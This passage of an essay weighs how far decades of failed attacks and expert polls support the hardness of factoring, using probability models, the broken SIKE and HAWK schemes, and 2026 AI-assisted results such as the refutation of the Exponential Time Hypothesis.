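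A failed search also counts for little if nobody could have recognized a success. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) proposes sorting assumptions by how easily a public challenge could refute them. In the best class, called efficiently falsifiable, anyone can publish a short random puzzle that is feasible to solve if and only if the assumption is false, and whose solution is quick to check. The assumption that discrete logarithms are hard qualifies because a method that works on a small share of the inputs in a group can be made to work on all of them.

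A method that factors one key in a million would fail on almost any single challenge number, so factoring needs a cleverer puzzle. Instead of a single number, Naor's puzzle gives a hash function and a target value, and asks for any two primes of the right length whose product hashes to that value. So many products qualify that some weak keys are almost certainly among them, and the solver can try the method on every candidate. For attacks that break RSA without factoring, Naor found only a longer challenge, which in this example would list about a million keys and ask the solver to break one.

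Most published challenges are single numbers, such as RSA-129. RSA Laboratories offered $200,000 for the factors of a 2048-bit number until it closed its contest in 2007. Nobody claimed the prize, which is evidence against an efficient method that works on most keys, but hardly any evidence against one that works on a few. Naor admits that the classification ignores how long and how hard people have tried to refute an assumption, although these efforts are a major reason for adopting one. A good challenge makes a record of such efforts possible, but only if people try to solve it.

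### Whether they would have found it and published it

The people who set factoring records have also made discoveries in neighbouring fields, so they would probably notice if a new idea there carried over to integers. But an attack can go unnoticed for years even when all the ideas it needs have been published, as happened with two of the systems described below.

Academics have strong reasons to publish a break of RSA, since it would make them famous, but intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep one secret. Barak (2017), in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, recalls that Ellis, Cocks and Williamson devised public-key cryptography inside the intelligence community a few years before anyone did so in public. Their employer, the British agency GCHQ, kept this secret until 1997.

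On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI in which the companies disclosed that both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The statement names neither factoring nor discrete logarithms, but it shows that people who can find attacks don't always publish them. The argument from failed attacks can therefore assume only that nobody has published an attack, not that nobody knows of one.

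### A simple model of the search

Suppose someone in 1977 gives even odds that a practical classical attack on 2048-bit RSA exists. If it does, searchers have a fixed chance h of finding and publishing it each year. After n years without a published attack, the person's credence that one exists should be

(1 − h)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − h)ⁿ).

If an attack exists and h = 2%, the probability that none is published in 49 years is 0.98⁴⁹, or 37%. If no attack exists, the probability is 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.37, which lowers the credence that an attack exists from 50% to 27%. The table gives the results for three values of h. All the inputs are invented, so only the arithmetic is reliable.

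| Chance of finding an existing attack in a year | Likelihood ratio of 49 years without one | Credence that one exists | Chance of a published break next year | The same with ten times as much search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.78 | 44% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 2% | 0.37 | 27% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.08 | 7.5% | 0.4% | 3% |

The probability that an attack exists depends heavily on h, the unknown chance that searchers would find an existing attack in a given year. The chance of a break next year varies much less, because after decades of failure, a high h means an attack probably doesn't exist, and a low h means searchers probably won't find one next year. If we start with even odds that an attack exists, the chance of a break next year is at most about 0.6% for any fixed h. Decades of failure are therefore much better evidence that RSA will survive another year of ordinary research than that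 no attack exists.

The starting odds matter too. With h = 2%, someone who started at 10% should now be at 4%, and someone who started at 90% should still be at 77%. So two people who agree about everything that has happened since 1977 can disagree widely today without either making a mistake.

It is more realistic to be unsure about h. Someone who started with even odds that an attack exists, and thought all three rates in the table equally likely, should now think there is a 29% chance that one exists. If one does, the slowest rate should now have a probability of 63%, up from a third. Every year without a break makes it less likely that an attack exists, but more likely that any attack that does exist is hard to find.

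Secrecy weakens the evidence in a similar way. If half the people who found an attack kept it quiet, the rate of published discoveries would fall from 2% a year to about 1%, and the credence that an attack exists would rise from 27% to 38%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

A simpler approach is to apply Laplace's rule of succession, without considering whether an attack exists. If something has not happened in n years, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next year. The same rule gave the estimate of 1/118 for the next claimed solution of P versus NP. For 49 years without a published break, it gives 1/51, or about 2%, which is nearly four times the model's figure for h = 2%.

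The two results differ because Laplace's rule starts by treating every yearly chance of a break from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It therefore gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero, which would be the true value if no attack existed. Under the rule, a break is certain to happen eventually and has a 49% chance of happening in the next 49 years, compared with 17% under the model.

The rule's estimate also depends on when the counting starts. The inventors of RSA pointed out that mathematicians had worked on factoring for three hundred years before them. Including those years lowers the estimated chance of a successful attack next year to about 0.3%, although Fermat and Legendre were not looking for attacks that need a modern computer. Laplace's rule is a useful check on claims that the chance is one in a million, but it can't replace a judgement about how likely an attack is to exist.

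### What faster search would change

Both estimates assume that next year's search will be like the average year's. AI may make that assumption false. With h = 2%, if AI systems did ten ordinary years' worth of searching next year, the chance of a break that year would rise from about 0.5% to about 5%. The credence that an attack exists would still be 27% at the start of the year.

If the search failed, however, the credence would also fall faster. Five years at the higher rate would be equivalent to fifty ordinary years and would lower it to 12%. This holds only if the searchers would publish what they found, because their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 if they would have stayed silent whether or not they found anything.

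AI may speed up some kinds of search more than others. Green wrote in July 2026 that AI systems excelled at applying known tools more thoroughly than people had, but had not yet shown the intuition needed for entirely new techniques. By the end of November, AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis, so a large increase in the search for attacks that need new mathematics now seems plausible too.

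### Discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic

The model's most uncertain input is how likely specialists are to miss an attack. Three assumptions that failed give some idea of this. The first was that discrete logarithms are hard to compute in fields of small characteristic, a problem closely related to the ordinary discrete logarithm problem. The elements of these fields are polynomials whose coefficients are remainders modulo a small prime, usually 2 or 3. Engineers liked these fields because their arithmetic is fast in hardware.

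In 1984 Don Coppersmith found a method for computing discrete logarithms in the fields with coefficients 0 and 1. Its running time has a = 1/3 in the L notation, the same value the number field sieve later achieved for factoring. Nobody published a lower value for 29 years. In February 2013 Antoine Joux lowered it to about 1/4, while Göloğlu, Granger, McGuire and Zumbrägel independently found related improvements. By June, Barbulescu, Gaudry, Joux and Thomé had a quasipolynomial method. The largest field in which anyone had computed a logarithm grew from 923 bits in 2012 to 6,168 bits in May 2013.

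No one has counted how many people had worked on the problem, but only eight wrote these papers. In late December 2012 and early January 2013, Joux announced that he had computed discrete logarithms in related fields of 1,175 and 1,425 bits, well beyond the previous records. That warning came only about a year before Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, early in 2014, completely broke a system that its designers had rated at 128 bits of security. Other researchers had re-examined that system after the breakthroughs and still estimated its security at about 95 bits, so the first estimate after a new attack can be far too optimistic.

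The new methods use a property that integers lack. When coefficients are taken modulo 2, the square of a sum is the sum of the squares: (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 = x² + 1, because 2 is equal to 0 modulo 2. This lets the methods produce many useful equations with very little computation. Nobody has published a way to apply the idea to factoring or to logarithms modulo a large prime. Few people were better placed to notice a connection than Gaudry and Thomé, but they used the ordinary number field sieve when they later took part in the record computations of 2019 and 2020.

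### SIKE

SIKE was a key-exchange system that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. It relied on the difficulty of finding an isogeny, a special kind of map, between two given elliptic curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying scheme in 2011. *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation* (Azarderakhsh, Campagna and colleagues, 2017) presented SIKE, and the team submitted it to NIST, the US standards institute, the same year. The paper lists eleven people, and many others studied isogenies.

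Confidence in SIKE grew as attacks failed. The first argument in *The Case for SIKE*, a talk by Costello, one of SIKE's designers, is "A decade unscathed". Costello admits to a strong partisan bias and quotes the more cautious Daniel Apon of NIST: "the problem is relatively new. Who knows here?" The team had shortened SIKE's keys in 2019 because further analysis suggested that the known attacks needed more computation than previously thought.

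According to Pope's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (2022), Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on SIKE with working code on 30 July 2022. It broke the smallest proposed key size in about an hour on one processor core. According to *Hot Cryptanalytic Summer with Steven Galbraith* (2022), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the attack broke every known set of parameters. NIST had chosen SIKE for a fourth round of evaluation less than four weeks earlier. Users would have had no time to react, since the first public result was already a practical break.

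The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before Jao and De Feo's proposal. The theorem concerns surfaces built from pairs of elliptic curves and had no connection to cryptography. The system didn't exist in the late 1990s, so a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022) is wrong to claim that some mathematicians had known how to attack it since then. There is no evidence that anyone connected the system with the theorem before 2022. The specialists in isogenies and the people who knew Kani's work were mostly different people. A long search by one group may therefore show little about what another group could find quickly.

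SIKE's public keys had an obvious peculiarity in that they contained the images of certain points under the secret map, as well as a curve. The two users needed these points to arrive at the same key. In 2016 Galbraith and others used the points to attack users who kept the same key for many exchanges, and SIKE included a defence against this. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that the points also helped in attacking some variants that nobody used. Castryck and Decru's attack also depends on them. Finding an isogeny without the points still appears to be hard, and SQIsign, a signature scheme based on isogenies, was among the nine candidates that NIST advanced in May 2026.

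### HAWK

HAWK, another of the nine candidates, was a signature scheme based on lattices, regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. An attacker had to work out how a known grid had been disguised. HAWK's designers introduced it in December 2022, and their submission to NIST's second round lists ten people. At least nine other researchers had published or presented work on its security by July 2026.

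This time there were plenty of warnings:

- In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that broke one of HAWK's original assumptions, and the designers amended the assumption to allow for it.
- In May 2025 van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew a further symmetry of the secret lattice could roughly halve the security level. They did not have such a symmetry and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK. They even presented it as support for the amended assumption. Pulles's talk *Hawk* (2025) brought the result to NIST's own conference in September.
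- In June 2025 Chevignard and Mureau (2025) discussed a fast method for a version of HAWK's underlying problem in certain other number systems, which again did not threaten HAWK itself.
- When NIST advanced HAWK in May 2026, its report warned of "relatively novel security assumptions", as a reply to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) points out.

Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry within weeks of that report. Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher directing the model was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

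*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that HAWK's security level falls from 150 to 108 bits for the smaller proposed key size and from 288 to 182 bits for the larger, a loss of 28% and 37%. Anthropic's announcement describes the key strength as cut in half, but what the attack roughly halves is the size of the lattice problem that an attacker has to solve. The code recovers keys only for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, and The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Both proposed sizes are still impractical to break, but the designers gave up because larger keys would have made HAWK uncompetitive.

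Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close to the one found with AI's help. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. People had apparently done most of the work already, so AI may have brought the discovery forward by only a short time. Even so, the HAWK case supports the view that a faster search can find attacks that combine published ideas.

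At least one warning about HAWK was unsound. On 25 June 2026 Nelson, Limbrey, Ling and Mendelsohn published a possible polynomial-time attack that depended on four unproven assumptions, which they called very plausible. They predicted that doubling a certain dimension would multiply the main part of the work by about eight. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing the attack over two days with the help of AI models. One quantity behind the predicted increase grew about 360-fold, and the crucial step, which had succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at the smaller size, failed in all 51 at the larger one. One of the four assumptions was apparently false. Lower confidence in HAWK was justified, but for reasons other than this attack.

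### What separated these assumptions from factoring

The table compares the three cases with the two main problems that no one has publicly broken. The credences come from the model with even starting odds and h = 2%. They are as of just before each attack or, for the last two rows, late 2026.

| Assumption | Years of public study | Model's credence that an attack exists | From first result to practical break | What the attack exploited |
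|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms in small characteristic | 29 | 36% | About a year | Squaring a sum is easy |
| SIKE | 11 | 44% | None | Extra points in the public key |
| HAWK | 3.6 | 48% | Not broken at proposed sizes | A hidden symmetry |
| Factoring | 49 | 27% | – | – |
| Elliptic-curve logarithms | 41 | 30% | – | – |

Age is the most obvious difference, but it is smaller than it looks. The value a = 1/3 was the best known for 29 years for discrete logarithms in small characteristic before it was improved, and it has been the best known for about 33 years for factoring integers of general form. Factoring has probably attracted many more people than SIKE or HAWK, though no figures are available to check this. The years of study also depend on what researchers knew at the time. Eleven years of work on isogenies would have been stronger evidence if the people doing it had known Kani's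 theorem.

Extra structure fits all three cases better, since each attack used something that the plain problem of factoring a number doesn't seem to have. But such patterns are easy to find afterwards. If someone considers 20 yes-or-no features unrelated to security, such as whether the inventors worked in Europe, and each feature has a one-half chance of applying to each of the five problems, there is a 72% chance that at least one feature perfectly separates the three broken problems from the two unbroken ones. A more careful test uses only criteria published before the attacks.

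Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, proposed a criterion. They objected that many new assumptions were hard to separate from the systems that used them, and argued that cryptographers should rely on assumptions independent of any particular system. SIKE fails this test because its extra points were there only to make the key exchange work. HAWK also does badly, since its designers had introduced the main lattice problem and tailored a second assumption to the scheme. Factoring passes easily, as mathematicians studied it for centuries before RSA. These results support the criterion, but not strongly, because many other new systems would also have failed the test and most of them have not been broken. Discrete logarithms in small characteristic pass too, although they had already been broken in 2013.

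Naor's 2003 criterion is whether a public challenge could refute an assumption. The assumptions behind all three systems meet it, and attackers solved published challenges for SIKE and HAWK. Meeting the criterion does not make an assumption more likely to be true, but failed attacks are stronger evidence for an assumption that meets it.

Barak, also writing before the attacks on SIKE and HAWK, is less confident that factoring is hard. Barak suggests presuming that a problem is hard unless it has structure that makes it easy. Factoring and discrete logarithms have a great deal of structure, not all of it understood, and it has already led to subexponential algorithms for factoring and for logarithms modulo a prime. Barak concludes that there is no strong evidence that either problem is hard. By this criterion, factoring differs from the broken systems in that nobody has yet found a way to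 exploit its structure far enough to make it easy.

The three cases were chosen because the assumptions failed, so they can't show how often a well-studied assumption fails. But they do show that a value of h as low as 2% a year is not absurdly pessimistic, even when dozens of specialists are looking for an attack.

### How few families public-key cryptography rests on

A better estimate would come from a long list of independent assumptions, some broken and some not. There are many candidates for ciphers and hash functions, which need no public key. Barak remarks that almost any large jumble of simple operations seems hard to reverse. But a public-key system needs a problem with enough structure to give the key's owner a shortcut, and attackers may be able to use that structure too.

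Barak counts only two main families of public-key systems. One is algebraic and includes factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves. The other is based on lattices and error-correcting codes, and it includes the knapsack system of 1978, which Adi Shamir broke a few years later. The galactic quantum attack of November 2026 concerned this second family. Systems outside both families, such as those based on isogenies, have had much less study. Counting every system as a separate success would exaggerate the evidence, because a fast factoring algorithm would break all of the hundreds of systems that depend on factoring.

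Barak illustrates how much current confidence depends on what people happen to have found by imagining that a mathematician named Dieter Chor discovered a fast classical method for both factoring and discrete logarithms in December 1977. Scientists might then have concluded that public-key cryptography was impossible in principle and distrusted every later proposal. The day before Chor's discovery, his world would have looked exactly like ours. The model gives one measure of how much the years since then should distinguish our world from his. With h = 2%, 49 years without such a discovery reduce the odds that a fast classical attack exists by a factor of 2.7.

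The belief that factoring is hard also depends more on failed attacks than the belief that P ≠ NP does. People have failed to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems too, but Barak gives a further reason to believe that P and NP differ. The belief is part of a simple theory that explains why thousands of problems are hard, because reductions connect them. No comparable theory predicts that products of two random primes are hard to factor, and no known reduction connects that problem with discrete logarithms.

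In practice, however, the same methods have worked on both factoring and discrete logarithms, including the number field sieve and Shor's quantum algorithm. A fast new method for one problem would therefore be strong evidence that a similar method exists for the other. It would be weaker evidence for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, where attempts to apply index calculus have failed since 1985.

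## What expert consensus adds to the evidence

Few people can weigh failed attacks and partial theorems, so most rely on what specialists believe. Specialists have a consensus when a large majority of them give the same answer to a question. They may agree because they have all read the same public evidence, because each has privately tried to show the opposite and failed, or because they trust colleagues who seem sure. An outsider who has read the public evidence learns something new only from the private attempts.

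Failed attempts seldom reach a journal. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002), the first of three surveys of theorists, quotes Ron Fagin of IBM, who spent a few days each year on P versus NP. Fagin had "proved" at least twice that NP and coNP differ and at least twice that they are equal. One of these proofs held up for about three days. The mathematician Béla Bollobás and a colleague went out to dinner to celebrate their own proof before they found a fatal mistake in it.

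A failed search for an attack is evidence of hardness only if the searcher might have found one. One reader of Aaronson's *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll* asked whether failed searches for fast algorithms would still count if third graders had done them. They would not, because a child would fail whether or not an algorithm existed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose a specialist has a 10% chance over a career of finding an attack that exists. The specialist would then fail with probability 90% if there is an attack and 100% if there isn't, so the ratio is about 1.1 in favour of hardness.

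### Why independence matters

Suppose ten experts each say that factoring is hard, and each is three times as likely to say so if it is hard than if it is not. If the ten opinions are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and someone who started at even odds should be 99.998% sure that factoring is hard. If all ten opinions rest on the same facts, the combined ratio is still 3, and the same person should be only 75% sure.

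The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the general rule. For two experts X and Y who both believe a hypothesis H, Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, splits the combined likelihood ratio into two factors:

If two experts, X and Y, both believe the hypothesis H that factoring and discrete logarithms are hard, their beliefs together multiply the odds of H by [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]. The second ratio is close to 1, and Y's belief adds little evidence, if Y would be almost as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true.

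After expert X has given an opinion, expert Y's opinion adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A disciple who always agrees with X contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the odds that X is right unchanged. So does someone who agrees with X 40% of the time regardless of the truth. Y can add evidence by doing separate work, or by looking for gaps in X's argument that X missed.

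Real experts fall between these extremes. Suppose that, after the first expert has spoken, each of the other nine would have a 95% chance of agreeing if factoring is hard and an 80% chance if it is easy, because a few of them would have noticed a weakness. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that factoring is hard by about 1.19. All ten experts together multiply the odds by about 14, which raises a probability of 50% to 93%.

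Adding expert consensus to the estimates from failed attacks would often be a mistake, because those estimates already include the experts' own failures. The model of the search used h, the chance that all searchers together would find and publish an existing attack in a year, and the experts are among those searchers. Experts can still help by making h less uncertain, so it is more useful to ask a cryptanalyst what they tried, how far they got and who else has tried the same things than whether they think factoring is hard.

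Experts trained in the same way may also fail for the same reason. For decades, researchers thought they knew the speed limit for hash tables, a standard way of storing data. Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2025) describes how Andrew Krapivin, then an undergraduate at Rutgers University, beat the limit while working on something else, without knowing about the hypothesis. The logician Anil Nerode told Gasarch that prejudice had kept famous mathematicians from solving problems even when they had developed all the necessary methods. He recommended always trying to prove both answers.

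### What the polls found about P versus NP

The best-documented consensus in the field concerns P versus NP. Gasarch polled theorists in 2001, 2011 and 2018 and published each poll's results the following year. The final column gives the share who chose P ≠ NP among respondents who answered either P = NP or P ≠ NP.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
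| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

Support for P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 88% of all respondents, mainly because fewer people declined to take a side. Among those who took a side, the share who chose P ≠ NP hardly changed in 17 years. Twenty-two people offered no opinion in 2002, but only seven said in 2012 that they didn't know or didn't care. Both polls accepted free-form answers. The wording in Gasarch (2011) was "Do you think P=NP or not? You may give other answers as well." The 2018 survey was an online form with boxes for yes and no, and all 124 respondents chose one.

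The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not represent the whole field. For the third poll, Gasarch (2019, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*) also reported separate results for respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem. Of these, 99% expected P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others.

Several of the dissenters were prominent, and their reasons varied:

- Bollobás believed "not too strongly" that P = NP, and thought that clever geometry and combinatorics might prove it without any revolutionary new tools.
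- Moshe Vardi called his bet on P = NP a protest vote. He had no deep intuition that it was true, but thought that the failure to find fast algorithms was weak evidence, because people had only begun to explore the space of possible algorithms.
- Yuri Gurevich expected P = NP, but with algorithms too slow to make the standard NP problems feasible in practice.
- Paul Vitányi also expected P = NP, and gave no reason.

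Many in the majority would have agreed with Vardi about the evidence. Richard Karp, who showed in 1972 that many familiar problems are NP-complete, believed that P ≠ NP but said that his only supporting argument was the failure of all efforts to find fast algorithms. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) warns against the opposite error of discarding all evidence short of a proof. He tends to agree with Aaronson that other sciences would have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature by now.

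The argument resumed in 2018, when Emanuele Viola announced that he believed P = NP. He pointed to past surprises and argued that researchers find new algorithms much more often than new lower bounds. Fortnow (2018) replied in *NP is Hard* that Viola had picked out the surprises and ignored the many theorems that turned out as expected. Algorithms are also easier to find than lower bounds, because a lower bound has to rule out infinitely many algorithms. Fortnow added that complexity theory had seen no major surprise since the early 1990s.

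Just over half of the claimed solutions on Woeginger's list are for P = NP, whereas the polls favor P ≠ NP. Ken (2020), in *Our Thoughts on P=NP*, suggests that it may be easier to imagine having found one working algorithm than having ruled out every possible one. People who claim proofs are therefore a poor sample of expert opinion.

### What the polls found about factoring

There is no comparable agreement about factoring. The 2012 poll included it only in an invitation to comment on other topics. Of the 21 people who commented on it, 13 (62%) thought factoring was not in P and 8 thought it was. The 2019 poll included the direct question "Is Factoring in Polynomial Time?" Of 108 respondents, 70 (65%) said no and 38 said yes, almost the same split as in 2012. Among Gasarch's experts, 62% said no, 31% said yes and 7% didn't know. He described neither group as confident.

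The comments were just as divided. Paul Beame thought it highly unlikely that factoring was in P, and Tom Wong doubted it because of the effort already spent on the problem. Peter Shor, whose quantum algorithm factors in polynomial time, didn't really see why a classical algorithm shouldn't do the same. One reader commented under Fortnow's post that the reader and Richard Lipton both still believed factoring was classically tractable, although Lipton had begun to doubt that P = NP. Aaronson thought that factoring was probably hard, but he was much less sure of this than of P ≠ NP. He compared his confidence in P ≠ NP to his confidence that a 500-foot marmoset from Venus wouldn't devour him the next day, but thought it would be less strange if factoring turned out to be easy.

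In Gasarch's 2012 poll, ten participants speculated that the NSA, the KGB or a similar organization might have a secret polynomial-time method for factoring. Nobody raised this possibility in the 2019 poll. Gasarch suggested this was because enough academics now worked openly on factoring to find any method within reach of current mathematics.

The question was about polynomial time, so the answers don't settle whether RSA keys are secure. Mitch Harris guessed that factoring takes slightly more than polynomial time, something like n^(log log n) for an input of length n. With base-2 logarithms and no other constants, that is about 2³⁸ steps for a 2048-bit key, or less than five minutes at a billion steps a second. A respondent could therefore answer "no" and still expect RSA to be insecure, or answer "yes" and expect only an algorithm that is impractical at real key sizes. Most respondents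 were also complexity theorists, few of whom work on attacking RSA. The claim that experts agree factoring is hard can be accurate only about the best published methods, because nearly a third of the experts disagreed with the majority on whether factoring is in P.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In late 2026, AI systems settled several questions on which experts had recorded their expectations. The result most relevant to hardness concerns 3SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds assumed the hypothesis.

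OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's has the same date. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites a third, which Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published in November and called elementary. The running time of the OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than εn for every ε > 0, so the hypothesis is false, but the improvement is tiny. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new bound is lower than the 2ⁿ steps needed to try every assignment only when n exceeds 65,536. The exponent doesn't fall to n/2 until n reaches 2²⁵⁶. Older algorithms solve 3SAT in about 1.307ⁿ steps, and the new bound is lower than that only above about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables.

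A weaker hypothesis from 1990 has not been refuted. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that satisfiability takes more than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for formulas of length L and every ε > 0. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the new algorithms do not refute this, because they do not lower the exponent to L^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues show that most of the old lower bounds still hold under the 1990 conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents. For example, colouring a network of n points with three colours so that linked points differ would still take more than 2^(n^0.99) steps for large n. They also list weaker hypotheses to use if this one fails too.

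Experts had been less sure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis than its wide use suggests. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces the probabilities that Ryan Williams had assigned to open questions. Williams gave the hypothesis 70% and P ≠ NP 80%. He gave only 25% to the strong version, which says roughly that trying all assignments is nearly optimal for formulas with long clauses. In an earlier talk, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he had apparently rated that version at about 1%. The new algorithms refute both versions.

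Gasarch hadn't asked about either version, though Beame suggested that he should. Theorists could use the hypothesis without believing it. According to the abstract of the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, the hypothesis would have many consequences whether it is true or false. At least one old forecast was also consistent with the new algorithms. In 2002 Ken Regan predicted that satisfiability could not be solved in much less than 2^(n/polylog n) steps, where "polylog n" is some power of log n.

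### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this repeatedly to blocks of a larger table lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered it to 2.376 by 1990. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and Andreas Maier wrote in November 2026 that many researchers had expected it to be exactly 2. Gasarch's polls didn't include this question, so it is unknown how many researchers expected this.

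OpenAI's October 2026 method for matrix multiplication has the exponent 9/4, and in November OpenAI proved that no method has a lower one. So experts had expected matrix multiplication to be easier than it is, and 3SAT to be harder. These mistakes go in opposite directions, so they don't suggest that experts always overestimate hardness.

Matrix multiplication also shows that a large improvement can follow a long period of little progress. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the exponent by only about 0.005, to 2.371. The next improvement was more than twenty times as large. The number field sieve's exponent for factoring has changed about as little since 1993, so this lack of progress is weak evidence that the sieve is close to the best possible method.

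### The 2026 scorecard

Most mathematicians expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, but it has not been proved. Computers have checked the first ten trillion zeros of the zeta function and found all of them on the central line. There have been dissenters here too, notably J. E. Littlewood, who wrote in 1962 that he believed the hypothesis was false. In 1914 Littlewood had shown that a well-known estimate of the number of primes is sometimes too low, although it had been too high in every case anyone had calculated.

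Most experts also expected L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Williams had put the likelihood of L = RL, a slightly weaker statement, at 95%. Aaronson believed L = RL about as strongly as P ≠ NP. But Gasarch remarked in 2019 that L = RL seemed harder to prove than ten years earlier and might not be true.

Opinion on the Unique Games Conjecture was divided and still changing in 2018. One reader of Fortnow's post had just moved from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true" because of a new partial proof, while another recommended patience.

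| Question | What most experts expected | Record of earlier opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | True | Williams: 70% | False |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | 2 | Informal | 9/4 |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | Informal, with a few named doubters | True |
| L = BPL | True | Williams: 95% for L = RL | True |
| Unique Games Conjecture | No clear majority | Scattered comments | True |

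Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. There was a majority view on four of the questions, and it was right on two of them, or on three of five if VP ≠ VNP is included. If experts had been 90% sure of each of the four answers, and the questions were independent, there would have been a 5% chance of two or more mistakes. If they had been 70% sure of the two answers they got wrong and 95% sure of the other two, the chance would have been 13%. This is some evidence of overconfidence, but its strength depends on how sure the experts were, and hardly any of them wrote down a probability.

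The sample is also biased, because a false belief that a problem is hard is easier to settle than a true one. Suppose experts hold twenty such beliefs and are right about eighteen. If AI systems can refute half the false ones but prove only 5% of the true ones, they would settle, on average, one false belief and 0.9 true ones. About half of the settled beliefs would then be wrong, although experts are right about 90% of all twenty.

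In the 2019 poll, Gasarch tested for this effect by asking people who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine three trusted colleagues waking them at 3 a.m. to say that someone had solved the problem, but not which way. Of 89 respondents, 17 said they would switch to P = NP. Gasarch was surprised so few would, because he would have switched himself.

### What the fall of the hypothesis means for factoring

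America 2.0 points out that the new algorithms concern satisfiability, not factoring. But anyone can rewrite "find p and q with pq = n" as a 3SAT formula that describes the multiplication step by step. For a 2048-bit key, long multiplication of two 1024-bit primes involves more than a million single-bit products, so the formula has over a million variables. With a constant of 1, the new algorithms would take about 2^1,000,000 steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for trial division and 2¹¹⁷ for the number field sieve.

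Faster multiplication doesn't help enough, because the best known methods still need about b log b variables for a b-bit number, and with that many variables the new running time grows faster than 2ᵇ. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports the same obstacle for several network problems, whose natural encodings also use about n log n variables.

The hypothesis that 3SAT takes exponential time was never evidence that factoring is hard. Factoring probably isn't NP-complete, so it could be easy even if the hypothesis is true.

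The failure should still slightly lower trust in expert agreement about hardness. Suppose someone thinks such agreement is right either 95% or 70% of the time, with equal probability, for an average of 82.5%. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis were a random example, its failure would lower that average to about 74%. If false beliefs are ten times as likely to be settled as true ones, as in the example above, the average falls only to about 77%.

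Even that change is too large when applied to the safety of RSA keys. The hypothesis was an exact claim about a growth rate, so an improvement far too small to matter in practice was enough to refute it. A similar improvement to the sieve would be a major theoretical result but would leave a 2048-bit key as safe as before. The refutation is a better reason to doubt that the sieve's growth rate is the best possible than to expect a practical attack.

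### Choosing between experts who disagree

When cryptanalysts disagree, an outsider must decide whom to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to settle the issue themselves, because experts have such an advantage in training. Factoring is a partial exception, since anyone with a computer can check two claimed factors by multiplying them. For other claims, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use.

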